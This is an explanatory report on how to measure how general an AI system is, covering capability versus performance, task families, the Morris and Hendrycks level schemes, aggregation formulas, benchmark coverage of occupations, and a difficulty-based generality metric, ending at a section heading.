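# Measuring how general an AI system is by what it can do

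## Capability, task and generality: the basic notions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A chess program can only play chess, while a large language model, a system that has learned to continue text from huge amounts of it, can draft letters, fix software and explain tax rules. Researchers call the chess program narrow and the language model general. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines general AI as a system that addresses "a broad range of tasks" with "a satisfactory level of performance", and narrow AI as a system that concentrates on defined tasks to address a specific problem. The standard does not specify how broad the range must be or what level is satisfactory.

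Laws now depend on the distinction between general-purpose and narrow AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal category of "general-purpose AI" to the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers models that display "significant generality". A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to prevent the early creation of superhuman AI, also relies on the distinction. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would restrict research into stronger general-purpose systems but permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

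Whether a set of tests can justify calling a system narrow depends on the meanings of a few words that people don't clearly distinguish in everyday speech.

### Capability and performance

Performance is the score a system obtained on a test in a given set-up, such as 94 of 100 words transcribed correctly from one recording made with one microphone. Capability is what the system can reliably do under stated conditions, such as transcribing clear English speech recorded in a quiet room. *Just aware enough* (2026) applies a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin to machine learning: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A tester can take "tries" to mean only that the prompt and the surrounding software direct the model to the task. On this definition, a lucky success does not establish a capability, since blind guessing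 gets a quarter of four-option questions right. A model that fails on a garbled recording may still be capable of transcribing speech.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark result is an inference about capability, and that the inference always rests on some theory of how ability produces answers, whether or not the tester states it. The simplest such theory, classical test theory, treats the observed score as a true score plus random error. If a model's true success rate is 70% and the test has 100 independent questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a score anywhere from 61% to 79% would be unremarkable. A longer test narrows that range. But Jo and Wilson point out that the errors of AI systems are often not random. The phrasing of a question, the standing instructions in the prompt and the setting that controls randomness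 in the output can all shift a score consistently up or down, and adding more questions with the same phrasing does not remove the shift that phrasing causes.

How much a score shows about a system also depends on how difficult the test items are. Scoring 70% on olympiad problems is much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than scoring 70% on primary-school sums. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) therefore reserves the word "capability" for results that take account of what each item demands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a hidden property of the system, separate from the properties of the test items, that explains and predicts success across tasks.

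The gap between performance and capability matters most when we call a system narrow, because that is a claim about what it cannot do. Reliable success at chemistry problems shows that a system has a capability in chemistry, but failure shows only that it failed in that set-up, since it may have capabilities that no test has yet brought out.

### Task, task family, domain and benchmark

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as a particular specification of a problem, usually a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions. For example, choosing a move in a rook endgame is a task in which the input is a position and the output is a move.

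A task family is a group of tasks that call for the same kind of skill. Endgames, openings and mating puzzles, for instance, all belong to the family of chess positions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study of how long a job AI systems can finish, gives the example of a crossword family that includes creating a 3-by-3 puzzle and creating a 5-by-5 one. One suite in that study holds 97 tasks from 46 families. Because a system that does well on one task in a family tends to do well on the rest, the researchers give less weight to tasks from large families. Without this weighting, for example, a program that can only make crosswords would score 90% on a test with 90 crossword tasks and ten tasks from ten other families, although it would pass in only one of the eleven families, or 9%.

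Domains are broader. Mathematics includes arithmetic, integration and proof, and vision includes face recognition and reading X-rays. Testers choose where to draw the borders, and one who counts openings and endgames as separate families of tasks doubles the tally for the same chess engine. Labels such as "narrow" depend on the same choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets self-driving cars aside as narrow systems, although driving takes vision, prediction and control. A self-driving car is narrow if we count its purposes, but it looks considerably broader if we count its component skills.

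A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One example is MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions that its makers intended to test general understanding and reasoning. Jo and Wilson observe that a single question in it may require factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning at once, so a higher total does not show which ability improved. They contrast this with an algorithm that detects a rare disease, where success clearly means finding the disease when it is present and raising no false alarm when it is absent. The scoring rule still needs thought. If ten of 1,000 patients are ill, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but misses every case.

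A list of the disease detector's tasks is much the same as a statement of its purpose, but no list of tasks can cover everything a general system can do. For this reason, according to *Just aware enough*, Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who has written extensively on measuring machine intelligence, argues that testers should judge specialised systems task by task and more general ones by their underlying abilities.

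### Other ways of drawing the line

The type of input or output is a poor guide to how general an AI system is, though it can be used to sort systems without testing what they can do. Some regulators use output type. Schwab and colleagues report that Singapore's framework for generative AI applies to systems based on output alone, so it covers a small content-generating tool but would exclude a very general model that generates no content. Input type has the same problem, since a chess engine can read positions and write moves as text, and so has the same input and output types as a chatbot.

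Training data is a more plausible alternative to capability as a basis for judging generality. A model trained only on chess games is very unlikely to be able to explain tax rules, so restricted data is good evidence that a model is narrow. But the amount of data and the training method are poor evidence of generality. A developer can train a model to predict hidden pieces of millions of unlabelled protein sequences, using the same technique that underlies language models, and get a system that is useful only for proteins.

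A capability criterion is attractive because it tracks what people can use a system for, which is usually what a buyer or regulator cares about. Any substitute measure can stop tracking this over time. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this problem "governance misspecification" and gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade.

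A capability criterion has the drawback that it applies only once the system exists. An authority that wants to stop a dangerous system before anyone builds it has to rely on facts a developer can state before the first training run, such as the training data and the planned amount of computing. The result also depends on which tests evaluators choose and how well they run them. It is reasonable to define "narrow" by capability and to treat inputs, outputs and training data as early, fallible evidence of whether a system is narrow.

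### General at what, how well and at what cost

Generality is always relative to a range of tasks, a standard of success and a budget of time or computing. The dependence on range is easiest to see in a formula. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model as its expected performance over an environment of tasks. For a finite list of tasks this is a weighted average:

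G = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₙfₙ

Here each f is the model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and each q is the weight of that task, with the weights adding up to 1. Dhar and colleagues imagine engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo, one of whom prepares only for handball and badminton. If that engineer's robot scores 1 in those two sports and 0 in polo, G is 1 over handball and badminton alone, 0.67 over all three sports with equal weights, and 0.2 if polo carries 80% of the weight. Because G varies this much for the same robot, a figure for generality is meaningless without the list of tasks and their weights.

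How general a system appears also depends on the standard of success. Suppose a small chatbot is broad but weak, scoring 0.4 in each of ten task families, while a chess engine is narrow but superhuman, scoring 1 in chess and 0 in the other nine. If the pass mark is 0.3, the chatbot passes in ten families and the engine in one. If the mark rises to 0.9, the chatbot passes in none and the engine still passes in one. The higher mark does not make the chatbot a narrow system, because a narrow system must be competent at something. Schwab and colleagues similarly insist that a general-purpose model need not be among the most advanced, because generality concerns the range of tasks and not strength relative to rivals.

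A pass mark is harder to set for general systems than for narrow ones. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, notes that testers can calculate a narrow system's accuracy on a task fixed in advance, but that open-ended output has no settled standard of correctness. Human ability is the usual benchmark, but it is also a choice. Magnus Carlsen is the strongest chess player many people can name, yet Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) remark in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that he is not good at chess compared with the best chess programs.

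What an AI system can do depends on the resources it is given. A chess engine plays better with a minute per move than with a hundredth of a second, and Carro and colleagues list limits on queries and on the amount of text a model may process among the conditions that a test report should state. How general a system is also depends on the resources allowed for adapting it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies "general-purpose" to systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes systems that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This broader definition needs a limit on the data and computing used for adaptation. Without one, hardly any neural network would count as narrow, because even a network that transcribes speech could become a translator with enough of both.

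Goldfeder and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from this, that even humans are not general. They argue that people seem general because they cannot perceive the tasks they are hopeless at. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem, and add that finite effort spread over ever more tasks leaves almost nothing for each. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have so little of these that they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

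Much of this disagreement disappears once each side states the budget and range of problems it has in mind. Hassabis and Musk set no limit on the budget, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues fix the budget and consider every possible problem. Most possible problems have no pattern to learn, so a theorem about all of them implies little about the tasks people actually set. Effort also divides less neatly between tasks than the argument implies, since learning to read helps with both law and chemistry. It is still fair to object when people use "general" without specifying a range.

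Even with the terms stated, the difference between narrow and general is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues for offering only two values, "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels instead. The top three are mastery of several different domains, of most human cognitive domains, and of all human cognitive domains. A claim that a system is narrow therefore needs to state the budget, the standard, the range of task families considered, and the few families in which the system reaches that standard within that budget.

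### Five test cases

This report tries out the measures on five kinds of system, including a chess engine and a speech transcription model. The chess engine is far stronger than any human at one game, so a measure that rates it as highly general is measuring strength instead of breadth. The transcription model turns recorded speech on any subject into text. Its output is the same kind as a chatbot's, but it does only one job.

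The protein-structure predictor takes a protein's sequence of building blocks and computes the shape the protein folds into. The scheme of Morris and colleagues classifies it as narrow, despite its scientific value. The small chatbot, a language model small enough to run on a phone, attempts almost any task but often gets it wrong. The frontier language model, one of the most capable of its day, handles writing, programming, mathematics and often images, at levels ranging from poor to superhuman. This unevenness makes it the hardest of the five to summarize in one number.

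## Breadth: how many kinds of task a system can do

The most direct way to measure how general an AI system is would be to count the kinds of task it can do. Breadth is the number or share of task families in which a system reaches a stated standard. For example, a system that passes in 40 of the 50 families on a tester's list has a breadth of 80% on that list. The tester must first decide which families to list, what score counts as a pass and how to combine the results into one figure. Most disputes over published measures of breadth are about one of these decisions.

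Evaluators can combine results by counting the task families a system passes or by averaging its scores. With a pass mark of 80%, counting gives a system that scores 79% in a family no more credit than one that scores zero. Averaging keeps that difference, but an average of 60% could come from a system that is mediocre at everything or from one that is excellent at some things and useless at others.

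### Performance levels in a narrow and a general column

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out an influential scheme for measuring systems' progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scheme rates systems on performance, meaning how capable they are compared with people rather than their test scores, and on generality, the range of tasks in which they reach a target level of performance. Performance has six levels. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. Narrow systems handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

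| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Gemini in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | none in 2023 |
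| 4, Virtuoso (later "Exceptional") | at least the 99th percentile | the game programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | none in 2023 |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so "Competent" requires more than matching the average person.

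Morris and colleagues combine results across tasks by requiring a minimum level on "most" cognitive tasks. If "most" means more than half, a system that is Competent in four task families out of ten and Emerging in the other six rates as Emerging. They judged the best language models of September 2023 in roughly this way, since those models were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. A drawback of the rule is that a system that is Competent in six families and fails completely in the other four could rate as Competent AGI, provided it can learn new skills.

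The table also lists the best language models of the time twice, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent Narrow AI for short essays and simple coding. In this scheme, "Narrow" can therefore describe either a whole system or one use of it, and a regulator using the label would need to know which was meant.

Morris and colleagues say that their placements are approximate and that definite ones will need a standard benchmark, which they leave to future work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of competing definitions of AGI, adds that the scheme needs a fuller account of how percentiles translate into levels and that it has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Until these exist, two careful testers can place the same model at different levels.

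### Degrees of generality

A table with only two columns, narrow and general, puts a car that can drive itself anywhere in a city in the same column as a program that plays one board game. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column for "specialized generalists", which include medical language models such as MedGemini. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace the columns with a scale. They argue that a reasonable forecast of an AI system's impact requires knowing how narrow or general it is. A specialised system can do serious harm in its own field, but it is unlikely to disrupt many sectors at once.

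Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has five levels, plus a zero for systems with no ability in any domain. At level 1, a system masters a single task, such as one game, and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. At level 2, it masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games. At level 3 it covers several different domains, at level 4 most human cognitive domains, and at level 5 all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at level 1, a Waymo self-driving car at level 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3.

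The Waymo rating is a clear improvement on the two-column scheme, because driving combines navigation, obstacle avoidance and traffic rules but stays within transport. The scale is coarse at higher levels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-3.5 share a level, although only the first could operate a computer. A system that works in three of 20 domains would also share a level with one that works in nine.

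The pass mark also changes, since levels 1 and 2 require mastery but level 3 requires only that the system "operate successfully". A small chatbot that masters nothing could reach level 3 on a lenient reading of those words and fail to reach level 1 on a strict one. Testers also need a list of domains to decide whether a system has moved from "several" to "the majority". Any legal test of breadth, such as the scheme from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, needs such a list too.

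### Ten human abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from psychology. Over the past century psychologists have given large numbers of people many different mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory organises the results into a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Most of the major clinical intelligence tests follow this theory.

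Hendrycks and colleagues divided a 100-point score equally among ten broad abilities. They used it to evaluate two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | decoding words, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
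| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing words, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
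| Visual processing | perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain score is the sum of smaller scores. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for inferring what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to a rule that changes without notice. GPT-5 scored 7, losing 2 points on induction and the point for adapting. It scored 0 on long-term memory storage, for which a tester might ask the model to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation or the plot of a film it saw the previous weekend.

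The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so a developer cannot get a high score just by training a model on one published dataset. The drawback, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept, is that two graders can reach different totals.

The project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition, lists the same two models, so the totals of 27% and 57% describe the best systems of 2023 and 2025, not those of late 2026. The scale is still usable, and it handles the easy cases well. A speech transcription model could earn the 4 points for speech recognition and little else, while a chess engine or a protein-structure predictor would score zero or close to it, however well it performed its own task.

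### Whether strength in one domain can make up for failure in another

A total of this kind is an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one domain offsets a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and that a kind of amnesia would then severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

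Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the total itself. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He uses the generalised mean:

Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of domains, each sᵢ is the score in one domain from 0 to 1, and Σ means adding over all domains. The tester picks p, which controls how much a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of 1/sᵢ. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

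Suppose one system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, a second scores 90% in nine and 10% in the tenth, and a third scores 81% in all ten.

| Way of combining | Nine at 90%, one at 0% | Nine at 90%, one at 10% | Ten at 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81% | 82% | 81% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 72% | 81% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| Share of domains at 80% or more | 90% | 90% | 100% |
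| Share of domains at 85% or more | 90% | 90% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean ranks the system with a complete gap equal to the system with even scores. The geometric and harmonic means rank the even system far ahead. When we count passes, the order depends on the pass mark, and raising it from 80% to 85% moves the even system from first place to last.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero however good the other scores are, and GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with one millionth. He then averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and about 24% for GPT-5. (He starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, where Hendrycks and colleagues give 57%.)

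The 24% depends heavily on the number substituted for zero and the range of p. With the ten scores in the table of domains, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 31% if zero is replaced by one thousandth, 15% if by one millionth, and 8% if by one billionth. The range of p matters just as much. Averaging over p from 0 to 1 gives about 45%, but averaging from −1 to 1 gives about 23%, because a system with a zero in any domain scores almost nothing when p is negative.

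Fourati supports his figure of 24% for GPT-5 by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored roughly 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, since percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. A better check would be to test many models and see whether his measure predicts which ones fail at tasks that need several abilities at once.

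The idea behind the measure is sounder than the exact number it gives. A system that cannot retain anything new will struggle with a project that lasts for weeks, however good it is at mathematics, and a measure of breadth should reflect that. Fourati shows how strongly his measure does so by imagining a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in memory storage, from 0% to 30%. The arithmetic mean rises from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean rises from about 15% to 54%.

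But the argument works only for domains that are essential. A deaf adult might get full marks in nine domains and zero in auditory processing. Their geometric mean would be zero, or 25% if the zero is replaced with one millionth, as Fourati does. Neither is a sensible measure of how general that person's intelligence is. Memory storage may be essential in a way that hearing is not, but the formula does not distinguish between them.

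### Where one domain ends and the next begins

The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the list. The earlier system with nine domains at 90% and one at 0% ties with the even system, at an arithmetic mean of 81%. If the tester splits one of its strong domains into five, it has 13 domains at 90% and one at 0%, and its mean rises to 84%. If the tester instead splits the domain at 0% into five, its mean falls to 58%. The even system stays at 81% in both cases, so the tester's choice of split determines which system ranks higher.

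The geometric mean avoids this problem because it is zero either way, but this stricter formula is far more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to merging domains. GPT-5 scored 0% for storing long-term memories and 40% for retrieving them. A psychologist could reasonably combine these into one long-term memory domain with a score of 20%. With nine domains instead of ten, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

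The rule for combining scores also matters within a domain. Fourati recalculates the domain scores from their parts and finds that GPT-5's auditory processing score falls from 60% to 33% if every part has equal weight, and almost to zero under a geometric mean. Its score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. Anyone who insists on a strict rule for combining domains has to explain why it should not also apply to the parts within each domain.

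Hendrycks and colleagues have a better basis than most for dividing abilities into domains, because they drew on a long line of research into which abilities go together in people. But abilities may group differently in machines. Psychologists group speech recognition with sensitivity to rhythm and musical judgement because the three tend to go together in humans. GPT-5 earned full marks for speech recognition and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling similar speech sounds apart. It also combined a perfect score in mathematics with no memory for new events, a profile that would be very unusual in an educated adult. If abilities do not group in machines as they do in people, a machine's domain score averages abilities that have little to do with each other.

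A list based on human abilities also leaves out skills that people lack, such as predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. This is fine for comparing AI systems with educated adults, as Hendrycks and colleagues intend, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how many kinds of useful or dangerous work a system can do.

Tools also make it harder to judge what a system can do. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by giving it long documents every time, or for its unreliable recall by attaching a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Morris and colleagues hold that testers should judge what a system can do, not how it does it. By that principle, a model that writes notes in a file and uses them correctly a week later has long-term memory. The two positions are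 closer than they look, because Hendrycks and colleagues also object that the workarounds take a lot of computation and fail when a task needs days or weeks of context. A tester can check for that failure by setting tasks of that length, and should report which tools the system had.

### Benchmarks that claim to cover everything

Most benchmarks are not based on a theory of ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares the influential ones to a museum in a Sesame Street story that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum's categories are arbitrary, with one room for carrots and another for things found on a wall, and the rest of the world is outside, through a door marked "Everything Else".

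Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests with "general language understanding" in its name. ImageNet had 20 times as many categories as the most popular earlier collections, and its creators described its coverage of the visual world as the most comprehensive available. Raji and colleagues argue that a large collection is not necessarily a comprehensive one. They would expect a test of general ability to use tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of that ability, but they find that these benchmarks are "samples of convenience", put together from whatever data was easy to get. They cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who had earlier complained that researchers competed for years to classify the irises and mushrooms in a popular collection of test data without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

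The ten-domain list of Hendrycks and colleagues partly answers this criticism because it rests on a theory. Raji and colleagues also make the stronger claim that no benchmark with a fixed dataset can measure general ability, since every dataset is finite and specific to some context. This goes too far if it means that a finite test can show nothing about tasks outside it. Pollsters can question a thousand people and draw conclusions about millions because they choose people at random from a known population. Hardly any benchmark designers choose tasks that way.

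Paid work is one population of tasks that someone has already listed. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists 18,797 tasks across 923 occupations. A lawyer's tasks, for example, include drafting contracts and advising clients. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks, compares this list with 29 existing benchmarks. Mercor chose benchmarks that require a system to carry out work instead of answering questions about it, that resemble real jobs, and that leading models have not yet mastered. A language model then matched each test item to tasks in the database, and Mercor checked some of the matches against human experts' judgement. A task counted as covered if at least five test items matched it.

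By this standard, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or 5% of the total, and at least one task in 208 occupations, or 23%. Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. All three figures describe the same 29 benchmarks, so measured coverage depends on whether we count tasks, occupations or hours, just as the choice of unit mattered for domains.

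Coverage is also uneven. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. They test many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks. *AI Agents for Human Work*, which also maps tests of AI agents onto real jobs, reports that such tests concentrate on programming, although 92.4% of employment is in other kinds of work.

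Mercor calls its results provisional. Its set of 29 benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is, and leaving out tests that models have already mastered may hide coverage of easier work. Mercor also sells benchmarks and says it hopes to fill the gaps it finds. Even so, coverage would have to be several times higher to reach half of working hours.

Suppose benchmarks cover a tenth of all work, measured in hours, and a model passes 80% of that tenth. Its breadth across the economy could be anywhere from 8%, if it fails at everything else, to 98%, if it succeeds at everything else. The benchmarks alone cannot narrow that range, because nobody chose the covered tasks to represent the rest.

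### Declaring a list and sampling from it

The natural reply to these objections is that breadth is relative to a list, which does no harm as long as testers say which list they used. Statisticians measure inflation by the price of a declared basket of goods, and the figure is useful even though a different basket would give a different figure. A tester could likewise name the O\*NET tasks as the list, draw 400 at random in proportion to their working hours, and test the system on each one. If it passed 60% of them, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), about 2.4 percentage points, and the tester could say with reasonable confidence that the system passes between 55% and 65% of the work on the list. Splitting a task into five would make no difference, provided the five parts shared the original task's hours.

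This reply deals with most of the partition problem, but it relies on a good list of tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database*, a Stanford working paper of October 2026 used interviews with workers to list the tasks in six occupations and found 79 that the official database lacks. The interviews matched only 75% of the tasks in the database, so neither list was complete. A random sample also has to include tasks that are hard to test, such as calming a patient or repairing a roof, because dropping them would make it a convenience sample again.

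Publishing a list of tasks also lets developers train for them. Mercor has extended GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work from 44 occupations, with held-out tasks that it keeps from developers. Five models from 2026 score between 79% and 86% on the public tasks but between 58% and 65% on the held-out ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 scores lowest of the five on the public tasks and highest on the held-out tasks. The drop does not prove that developers trained on the public tasks, because the held-out ones may be harder, but greater difficulty alone would not obviously change the models' order. The safest arrangement is to publish the population of tasks and the sampling rule, and to keep the sampled tasks secret until the test.

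The choice of list hardly matters for some systems. A chess engine has a breadth close to zero on any list that isn't mostly chess, whether it covers occupations or human abilities. But a self-driving car looks narrow on a list of occupations and much broader on a list of component skills. Random sampling makes either figure more precise but doesn't show which list to use. A transport ministry that wants to know which jobs the car could take over needs the list of occupations, while an engineer who wants to know what else its software could do needs the list of skills.

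## Generality separated from level of ability

Measures of breadth start from a list of task families, and their results change when a tester splits or merges entries on the list. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with a ranking of tasks by difficulty. Under this ranking, a fully general system solves every task up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. Capability is how far up the scale a system gets, and generality is how completely it covers the tasks below that point. A program that proves hard theorems but can't do basic addition is therefore capable but specialised.

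The measure needs no other systems for comparison, unlike the general factor, which is a statistic about a whole population of test-takers and cannot show whether any one of them is a specialist.

### Why uneven scores can mislead

A simpler way to detect specialisation is to measure how much a system's scores vary between tests. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example in which this method fails. Two systems each take six tests of four questions and get 15 of the 24 questions right. The variance between tests is 0.016 for the first system and 0.203 for the second, which fails two tests completely. The first system therefore looks more general by this method.

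Sorting the questions by difficulty reverses this conclusion. The second system consistently answers the easy questions and fails mainly on the hard ones. The first fails about equally often at every difficulty, because it cannot answer any question from one of the four subjects. Variation in scores between tests is a sign of specialisation only if the tests are equally hard, and test designers rarely make sure of that.

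### From a curve to a number

An agent characteristic curve plots a system's success rate against task difficulty. For each difficulty h, the tester averages the system's results on all tasks of that difficulty and gets ψ(h), a number from 0 to 1. Adding a thousand more easy questions of the same kinds leaves the curve where it was, although it would raise an ordinary average score. Capability is the area under the curve:

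Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh

A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has an area of 5 × 1, so its capability is 5.

Generality depends on where along the scale the successes fall. The first moment of the curve counts each success in proportion to its difficulty:

M = ∫hψ(h)dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. If it solves everything up to Ψ and nothing beyond, that average is exactly Ψ/2. Any other system with the same capability must have gaps lower down and successes higher up, so its average is higher. The spread S turns this excess into a number in the same units as difficulty:

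S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, which becomes infinite when the spread is zero. If difficulties run from 0 to a maximum q, a normalised version stays between −1 and 1:

γ = 1 − S²/(Ψ(q − Ψ))

Two agents can have the same capability but different generality. Suppose difficulties range from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every task up to 5 and none beyond, so its capability Ψ is 5 and M = 12.5. Its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality γ is 1. Agent B solves half the tasks at every difficulty, as a perfect specialist in half the domains would. Its capability is also 5, but M = 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its γ is 1 − 25/25 = 0.

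The table adds some simplified versions of the report's test cases. It assumes ten domains that are equally common at every difficulty.

| System | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Normalised generality γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: everything up to 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent B: half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tasks above 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |
| Small chatbot: everything up to 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
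| Chess engine: everything in one domain | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Everything in nine domains | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Frontier model: everything up to 4, half of the rest | 7 | 3 | 0.57 |

The chatbot gets the top score for generality although it can do very little, and the chess engine gets 0 although it plays perfectly. Both results fit the idea behind the measure, but it is harder to accept that a system that masters nine domains gets the same γ as one that masters a single domain. Any flat curve has a γ of 0, however high it lies, so only capability distinguishes these two systems. γ shows whether a system's failures are concentrated on hard tasks, and it cannot replace a count of the kinds of work the system can do.

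High generality is useful because it makes a system predictable. If a fully general system solves one task, it will solve every easier one, so a user who knows how hard a new task is can tell whether to give it to the system. Of two fully general systems, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

In practice, success rates fall gradually as tasks get harder, not all at once. If the fall follows the S-shaped curve of a normal distribution, the spread equals that distribution's standard deviation. A spread of 1 then means that success falls from 84% one level below the midpoint to 16% one level above it. A gradual fall need not come from specialisation, since a careless system also fails some easy tasks. In *I.G*, an earlier report on the same idea, Hernández-Orallo (2018) deals with this by counting a task as solved only if the system's success rate on it would reach a threshold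 such as 70%. Testers who see only one attempt at each task cannot make this correction, so their estimates of generality mix specialisation with carelessness and luck.

### What people, animals and programs scored

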